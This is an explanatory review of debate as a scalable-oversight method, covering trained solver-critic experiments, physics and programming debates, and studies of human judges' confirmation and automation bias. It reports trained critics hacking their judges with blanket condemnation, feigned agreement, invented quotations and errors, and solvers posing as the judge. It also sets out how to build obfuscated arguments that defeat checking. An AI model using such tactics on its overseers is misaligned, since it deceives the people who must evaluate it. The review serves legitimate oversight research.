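The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the starting version. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points across 433 questions. Trained consultants also became more convincing, winning 50% of sessions instead of 36%, but judge accuracy did not change. More persuasive consultants thus no longer reduced accuracy when the judge agreed less readily.

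By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure varied so much that the drop is barely statistically significant, and nearly all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the speeches without training it as a judge. It and the original judge ranked the debaters almost identically (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultant had probably learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the judge used in its training.

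Most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides, as the double consultancy figures showed. Some of that advantage did not require the judge to compare the sides directly. Judging two consultants separately, one for each answer, and averaging the results raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, compared with 77% in debate.

The experiment shows that training for persuasion does not always harm the judge. But apart from having read the story, these debaters were much less capable than their judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters, and a small model may be bad at finding a stronger judge's weaknesses.

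### Training a solver and a critic

Two mathematics experiments from 2026 come closer to the original proposal, because the first debater, the solver, chooses its own answer. The solver proposes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Researchers reward the solver for acceptance and the critic for rejection. They check the solutions against an answer key but do not use it to reward the debaters.

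Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic, and a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. They compared two-turn and four-turn debate with training the solver without a critic and training it directly on the answer key. All four methods made the solver more accurate. Debate of either length worked better than training without a critic, but worse than training on the answer key. These differences mostly disappeared when the judge was as capable as the debaters, because it could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

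In the four-turn debates, however, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to appear to agree at first and attack only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

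The solver could keep improving while its judge got worse because training can still push a solver towards correct answers if they earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If, for example, a judge accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution would earn four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. But the judge would still reject 80% of correct solutions, so anyone who relied on its verdict to decide whether to trust a particular solution would usually be misled when the solution was correct.

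Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate for this judge hacking. The critic gained nothing by being honest about a correct solution, and it had the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show to be false, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, but they are unsure whether these changes would only lead to subtler exploits. Their main results come from one training run per condition, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the solver without a critic. The evidence for the improvement in accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence for judge hacking, which they saw directly in the transcripts.

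Kenton and colleagues reached a more hopeful result with harder problems, more capable models and a word limit for the critic. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model as both solver and critic, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Debate's peak accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which here meant training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that debate's accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

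Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

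The critic's own behaviour was less reassuring. It often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In some runs, the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward had overridden the instructions, so the critic rarely conceded and behaved the same whether it was told to be honest or to make the strongest case against the solver.

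When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. But the solver's replies were often aggressive too, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making the debate more honest.

These results are closer to those of Wells and colleagues than they first appear, because in both experiments the critic learned to exploit the judge when nothing prevented it. Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with RLAIF, which is consistent with the critic still doing some. They attribute part of the difference to the easier problems in Wells and colleagues' experiment, most of which the model could solve before training.

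They also tried using the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. A critic rewarded only for telling correct solutions from wrong ones learned to do so reasonably well. Learning to convince the judge was much slower, so a judge that is easy to mislead can still be hard to correct. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent, or the critic's arguments may seldom have changed them.

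### What this means for human judges

All of these training experiments used language models as judges. Arnesen and colleagues' judge came closest to a person because it had learned from human verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that language model judges favoured longer arguments, were overconfident, and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to the order of the answers as people were, but weaker models were much more sensitive. The rates of judge hacking in the training experiments are therefore not estimates of how often trained debaters would deceive people.

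Some evidence about human judges comes from models trained without an opponent. As Kenton and colleagues note, Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. Consultancy was meant to represent this danger. It is still unknown whether a trained opponent would protect people from it or learn to mislead them too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes judge exploitation as an open problem, and panels of judges are one suggested remedy.

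### Resolving disagreements instead of winning debates

A more radical response is to stop rewarding persuasion. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a protocol based on human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step of reasoning that divides them. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then gives a verdict.

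The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, that exactly one of two strong models had answered correctly. Two much weaker language models served as judges. In the debate condition, each strong model had to defend its original answer throughout. The researchers also tested double consultancy for comparison.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
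|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by about 13 percentage points but double consultancy by only five, and with GPT-4o and Claude it did worse than double consultancy. Always accepting the better model's first answer would have been more accurate overall than any of the protocols, although a weak judge might not know which model was better. The results are discouraging for debate because these judges did better when they read two independent arguments than when they read the same models arguing against each other.

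The judge had very little influence on how disagreements were resolved. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the researchers' count, a GPT-4o-mini judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Accuracy therefore depended on whether the model with the right answer convinced the other one. When the model with the wrong answer prevailed, the judge almost never rejected that answer. The models' stated confidence was little help, because they usually reported high confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

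This makes the protocol less vulnerable to a judge's mistakes but more dependent on the models' honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the correct answer, and they warn that two models may agree on a wrong answer. They did not train any models with the protocol, and training that rewarded agreement could encourage models to agree quickly, whether or not they were right. Debate is meant to work even when a model would lie if it could get away with it, so these results do not show that disagreement resolution could replace debate.

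Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude as the advisers, it was 6.3 percentage points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar threshold on programming, logic and mathematics tests, where debate improved on consultancy only if the judge was already capable enough.

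## Physics and programming debates beyond the judge's competence

In physics or programming debates, the judge may see the whole problem and still be unable to follow the arguments, whereas a judge who cannot see a story can still understand everything debaters write about it. AI systems that surpass people will often have such an advantage in skill over the judge, who cannot make up for it by asking for a missing passage.

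### Physics puzzles for laypeople

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for debate rules that would let laypeople judge physics problems reliably. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team used short puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.

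One person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. It gave up statistical comparisons with an unaided judge, partly because a fixed target was quicker to check. The work therefore mainly records how debates failed and what the team changed, and does not measure how much debate helped.

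In the early debates, the two sides exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters. Mechanical Turk workers rushed through them, but smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters were also unreliable. Dishonest debaters could evade questions. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether uneven density would change the answer, and the opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Dishonest debaters could also divide a problem into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

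Ambiguous wording caused more trouble. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Whether the displacement increases depends on what counts as the iceberg. More ice ends up below the waterline, but it only replaces the air that was there, so ice and air together displace as much water as before. If the opponent denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone. If the opponent denied that the water would spill over, the debater could use "displacement" to mean ice and air together, because an increase in that would make the water spill. Honest debaters often failed to explain this to a judge within 250 characters.

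The team changed the rules in response to each tactic. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on the later changes in December 2020.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Evading questions | Each round narrows the dispute to one claim, and the judge decides the debate on the final claim |
| Making true claims that suggest a false answer | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
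| Changing what a word means | Debaters may cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Returning to the same dispute to prolong the debate | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next dispute |
| Overstating certainty | Scores reward accurate probabilities |

Cross-examination is easiest with AI debaters, because developers can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer instead.

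The debates needed a rule to discourage overstated certainty because the better estimate can lose most of the time. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the opponent gives it 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever was closer to the outcome, the opponent wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the opponent gains very little when the claim is true and loses heavily when it is false, so the honest estimate scores about 0.086 higher on average.

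After online workers gave poor verdicts, the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could reason carefully but still needed help with the physics.

### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to an argument, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw in it. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

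Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which few of its many steps are wrong. A dishonest debater can construct such an argument by guessing.

Suppose the liar is defending a false claim, F. The liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, it is the assertion of A, and if A is true, it is the assertion that A implies F. The honest debater knows this much but not which one to attack. The liar then supports each assertion with two more claims, using two further unsettled statements, B and C:

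1. B implies A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A is true.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If claim 3 is true, then A implies F.

Claims 1 and 2 together would prove A, and claims 3 and 4 would prove that A implies F. That implication is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the four claims fails.

| Statement A | Other statement | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
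| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

If the guesses are independent, each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. The liar can split every claim again, which doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. A sound argument of the same length would pass every check. So a judge who started out 50% confident that the argument was sound would be only about 53% confident after 100 checks without an error.

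The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about the physics puzzles, they reached around 30 steps before they were halfway through. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. An expert may reach the answer quickly using concepts and intuitions learned from many similar problems, but needs far more steps to justify those to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI systems, whose short computations can become infeasibly long when written in a form that people can judge.

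The honest debater could respond by arguing that the opponent's case is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would work reliably, since an expert's suspicion may come from experience that is hard to put into an argument. Alternatively, both debaters could write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote unsupported passages from the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and the original aim was to handle much longer ones.

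Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is uncertain how often the tactic would succeed. They were also less sure that it would help liars in free-form debates, where liars already had easier tactics. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues have since returned to free-form debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026). Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, but a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to reduce the risk.

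### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University later tried to create a similar gap in skill with AI debaters. They showed people with no programming experience a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output was correct. The judges had help from either a debate between two language models or a consultancy, and could also search the web.

The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, four questions, ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy functions in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about harder ones in the second. With ten sessions per condition, one verdict changes accuracy by ten percentage points.

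Even in consultancy, judges were right so often that the researchers concluded the experiment was not a valid test. The models argued badly for wrong answers on easy questions, and on harder questions they made mistakes whichever answer they defended. One consultant had to claim that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would find one in "Hello world", and resorted to a "metaphorical" reading of the code. Another consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. In one debate, a model argued for its opponent's answer.

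Some questions were also within the judges' ability. One judge worked through the code by hand and reached one of the two answers without relying on the models. The researchers stopped the project in this form but did not treat it as evidence against debate. They thought a valid test would need models better at arguing for wrong answers. Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever its instructions suggested lying, so the researchers had to remove those instructions.

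According to their explanations, the judges often relied on how a model argued and did not check the code. They distrusted consultants who avoided questions and debaters who contradicted themselves. These signs helped against clumsy liars but would not expose a consistent one. One judge leaned towards a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant was right, but a liar could also have repeated the same evidence.

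### When criticism helps a weaker judge

Most larger experiments on gaps in skill between debaters and judges have replaced the human judge with a weaker language model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and problems with images. The debater was usually Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one.

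Debate was more accurate than consultancy on all nine tasks, although consultancy is a weak baseline. Judges were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. On questions with no hidden text, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The results on hidden stories may therefore not apply to questions that require more skill.

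Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant that chose a wrong answer convinced the judge as often as one that chose the right answer. Adding an opponent made judges a little less likely to accept right answers but much less likely to accept wrong ones. This trade-off is useful when training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges would have done better with training, because developers usually train models to answer questions, not to judge debates.

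In 2026, Elasky and colleagues examined more closely when an opponent helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. Neither condition required a model to defend an assigned answer.

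The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. It also shows how often the judge checked claims for itself in cases where its verdict was right.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate minus consultancy | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.3 points | 99% | 98% |
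| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +13.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.1 points | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.7 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the criticism as something to check. In all five pairs, the critic was better at finding mistakes than at producing solutions, so that alone is not enough.

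A critic helped the judge reject a wrong solution to a programming problem about building a tree, a branching network of points. The program had to decide whether the sizes of all the branches in a tree with n points could add up to a given total, s. The proposed solution rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a tree with three points cannot have a total of 3. The judge recalculated the minimum, tried this case and rejected the solution.

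In another debate, a critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was zero. The gpt-oss-20B judge appeared to check this case in a table, but it relied on a special rule that was not in the code. It then dismissed the criticism with high confidence.

Even the strong results may depend less on checking than the table suggests. The Qwen3.5-35B judge correctly classified about 88% of cases when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that judges were probably often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The checking rates do not rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

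Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so these results also cannot show whether one would be enough alone. The gpt-oss-20B judge did not gain significantly from debate on programming problems, but on mathematics problems it scored 5.8 points higher with debate than with consultancy. However, it did just as well on mathematics when it saw only the solution and no arguments, so debate avoided the harm done by one-sided persuasion but did not improve on the judge working alone.

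Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing later replies changed few verdicts, so a single round of criticism is an alternative that uses less compute when no one is training the debaters. But these critics were free to agree and had no incentive to mislead. Julian Michael, who had led the earlier experiment with human debaters, objected that the design was closer to a grader with extra help than to an adversarial debate. The conditions may be harder to meet once training rewards critics for winning.

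### What people can check

The size of the disputed claim matters because a human judge has to check the criticism. A non-programmer may not understand an algorithm but could work through one short example that breaks it. The screening test used for the physics debates suggests a way to find judges who have the patience to do this but still know less than the debaters. The test does not give judges the skill they need when even the smallest disputed step is technical.

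Developers could test both conditions before relying on human verdicts. Elasky and colleagues suggest a similar audit for language model judges, using a small set of questions with known answers. With human judges, developers could use such a set to compare the critic's accuracy with that of judges who see only the proposed solution, then check whether judges test the critic's objections or accept them on trust. Asking judges to explain their verdicts would help, although they may give a convincing explanation without having checked the objections.

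The accuracy figures for models should not be applied to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that people and weaker models responded differently to debate, so a person may benefit from debate even where a model does not. People also have less time. The physics judges had ten minutes, while a language model can check thousands of steps quickly.

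An obfuscated argument defeats even a careful judge, because the honest debater cannot point to a false step. Michael and colleagues warned of a related problem, in which both debaters do best with arguments too complex for the judge and the debate ends in a stalemate. Choosing more attentive judges would not solve either problem. A judge who admits they cannot decide at least avoids rewarding the wrong answer, but to do this, judges must recognise when an argument is beyond them.

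## Judges with prior beliefs or trust in the AI

Judges usually begin without an opinion when a debate is about a hidden story or an unfamiliar program. On public controversies they often have one, and they may also have a view on how far to trust the AI. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, causes systematic errors. So does automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it.

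### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people who disagreed about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

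The researchers used 121 claims that experts had labelled true or false by checking them against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients hospitalised with COVID-19. A judge's general views were not enough to judge such claims correctly, since someone who believes masks work may still be wrong about cloth ones. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

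In each session, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judge gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before seeing any arguments, then gave both again after three rounds of argument. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In a consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned answer. The judge could ask questions in both formats. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judge saw only the arguments and could not open the sources. The study produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average.

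| Judge accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports in its conference abstract that debate has an advantage of 10% overall, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics. These figures are the percentage-point differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy. During debate, accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups. The mainstream figure is larger because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by five.

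Even this difference between the groups may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge's beliefs and found no significant effect (p = 0.13). The sceptics' 4.7 points are also not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the same paper gives p < 0.01.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not randomly assign judges to the two protocols. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Initial accuracy was similar in both phases, so the chosen judges probably did not know much more about COVID-19. But they may have read arguments more carefully, and they had already had practice. Some of debate's ten-point advantage may therefore come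 from the choice of judges. The seven-point improvement during debates does not depend on this comparison, though the study had no group that reconsidered their answers without AI.

### Correcting beliefs and confirming them

A larger gain for one group of judges does not show that debate confirms beliefs that were already right, because mainstream and sceptical judges were both right about some claims and wrong about others. A better test is to compare sessions where the judge's first answer was right with sessions where it was wrong. The published percentages are detailed enough for this comparison.

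| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Sceptical, debate | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 25% | 49% |

Judges corrected wrong answers about as often after a debate as after a consultancy. Debate's whole advantage was that judges who started with the right answer kept it more often. Confirmation bias alone would not explain this, because judges who simply stuck with their first answers would also have corrected fewer of their mistakes. Judges were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one after a debate, compared with about one and a half times after a consultancy.

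In a debate, someone always defends the judge's first answer, whereas a consultant may attack it with no one to reply. When a consultant argued against a judge who was right, mainstream judges gave up the right answer 61% of the time and sceptics did so 39% of the time. Mainstream judges also sided with the consultant more often overall, in 78% of sessions compared with 67% for sceptics. The groups may therefore have differed in how much they trusted the AI, which could explain the uneven gain better than their beliefs about COVID-19.

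Judges kept more than half of their wrong first answers after a debate. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong also became more confident, by about 10 points on the 100-point scale after a debate and 20 after a consultancy. Debate helped less when mistaken judges were more confident at the start. It corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with strong confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the strongly held ones, though the difference from debate is not significant.

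Judges' confidence became a somewhat better guide to their accuracy after a debate and a worse one after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. The average score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Even after debates, judges scored only slightly better than if they had always reported 50%, and they remained overconfident when they were most certain.

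Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge in place of their human judges, giving it a profile of each person's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. With a profile, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they did not. Without one, it was right after 69.8%, almost the same as people. But the profiles did not make its verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating. In debates, it agreed with the matching person 66% of the time with a profile and 68% without one. For comparison, two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. The profiles may therefore make an AI judge more accurate, but its verdicts are weak evidence about how people with those beliefs would respond.

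### Judges who know the AI is usually right

A judge has no reason to trust a consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time. But in ordinary use, an AI system chooses its own answer and is usually right, and the people checking it know this. A judge in this setting, called open consultancy, can do well just by agreeing. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether simple forms of help make people better at catching the AI's mistakes.

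Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an optimistic result from 2022. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could question a language model answered exam-style knowledge questions better than either the people or the model alone. The reanalysis found that longer conversations went with worse answers, which casts doubt on the natural explanation that people had learned to spot the model's mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

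Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at judging arguments. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to a random 20% of the questions and guesses at the rest. Alone, the person scores 60%. If they accept the model's answers on the rest instead of guessing, they score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. Once the model also correctly answers every question the person knows, the pair does no better than the model alone.

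The message counts do not prove that this happened, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear in the reading questions in the 2022 experiment. But the possibility shows that a person and an AI can together do better than either alone without providing oversight that would still work on a more capable model.

**Arguments for both answers.** For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that most people could not answer from their own knowledge, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants could not look anything up, and they knew that GPT-3.5 was usually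 but not always right. Half of them also read an argument for each answer before the conversation.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% that GPT-3.5 scored alone. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. Offering a small bonus for good questioning strategies made no difference.

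On the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, however, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss on the others. This benefit is easy to miss in the overall figures because GPT-3.5 got only a quarter of the questions wrong. Even a 16-point gain on those would raise overall accuracy by just four points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

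The arguments may have made people more cautious without making them more discerning. From a starting point of 50%, the average shift would have taken participants who read the arguments to about 74% confidence in GPT-3.5's answer, compared with 83% for those who had not read them. There was no significant sign that the arguments helped participants tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Caution can keep a judge from accepting a wrong answer while leaving most right verdicts unchanged, because a judge who is 74% confident still picks the same answer as one who is 83% confident. It also fits the worse Brier scores of participants who read the arguments, since the others had placed more confidence in a model that was right three times out of four.

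Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in what it said, worked out the answer from separate facts it gave them, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

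For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the internet for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

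The lists did not help. Participants who received one were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, whom the researchers offered $15 per correct answer. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert. In a question about two Lojban translations, for example, one suggestion was to check the words for "At the funeral, I", although both translations began with the same words. The lists made participants less willing to trust GPT-4 when it was right, but no less willing when it was wrong.

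Participants in both groups ended their research more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. They suggest that participants found support for some of GPT-4's claims and took it as support for the whole answer.

Internet searches may also tend to mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Only ten people did so, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small and its scores too varied to show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the AI's answer first.

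Neither experiment included a full debate with rebuttals. The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* states that its null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". In 2025, however, the researchers knew of no published experiment in which people did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy with a leading model. In all the human experiments where debate beat consultancy, the consultants were assigned the answer to argue for.

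### How the AI's error rate changes the result

The choice between these baselines matters because a judge's overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the judge's accuracy is R when the AI is right and W when the AI is wrong, the judge's overall accuracy is (1 − e)R + eW.

In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the figures were about 82% and 38%. These rates were almost the same even though the people, questions and models were all different. Overall accuracy was 60% in the COVID-19 study and 71% in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, mainly because the AI was wrong in about half the cases in the COVID-19 study and a quarter in the other.

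The AI's error rate can also determine whether a protocol appears to work. Suppose judges are accurate 82% of the time when the AI is right and 38% of the time when it is wrong. A hypothetical protocol makes them more suspicious, so their accuracy falls to 77% when the AI is right and rises to 53% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy improves only if the AI is wrong more than 25% of the time.

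| AI is wrong in | Accuracy without the protocol | Accuracy with the protocol | Accuracy from always agreeing with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| 25% of cases | 71% | 71% | 75% |
| 10% of cases | 78% | 75% | 90% |

The judges behave the same way in every row, yet the protocol helps in the first, makes no difference in the second and does harm in the third. A protocol that gains g points when the AI is wrong and loses l points when it is right breaks even at an AI error rate of l/(g + l), which here is 5/20, or 25%. Two real effects can therefore cancel out to give an overall result of zero, so researchers need to report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

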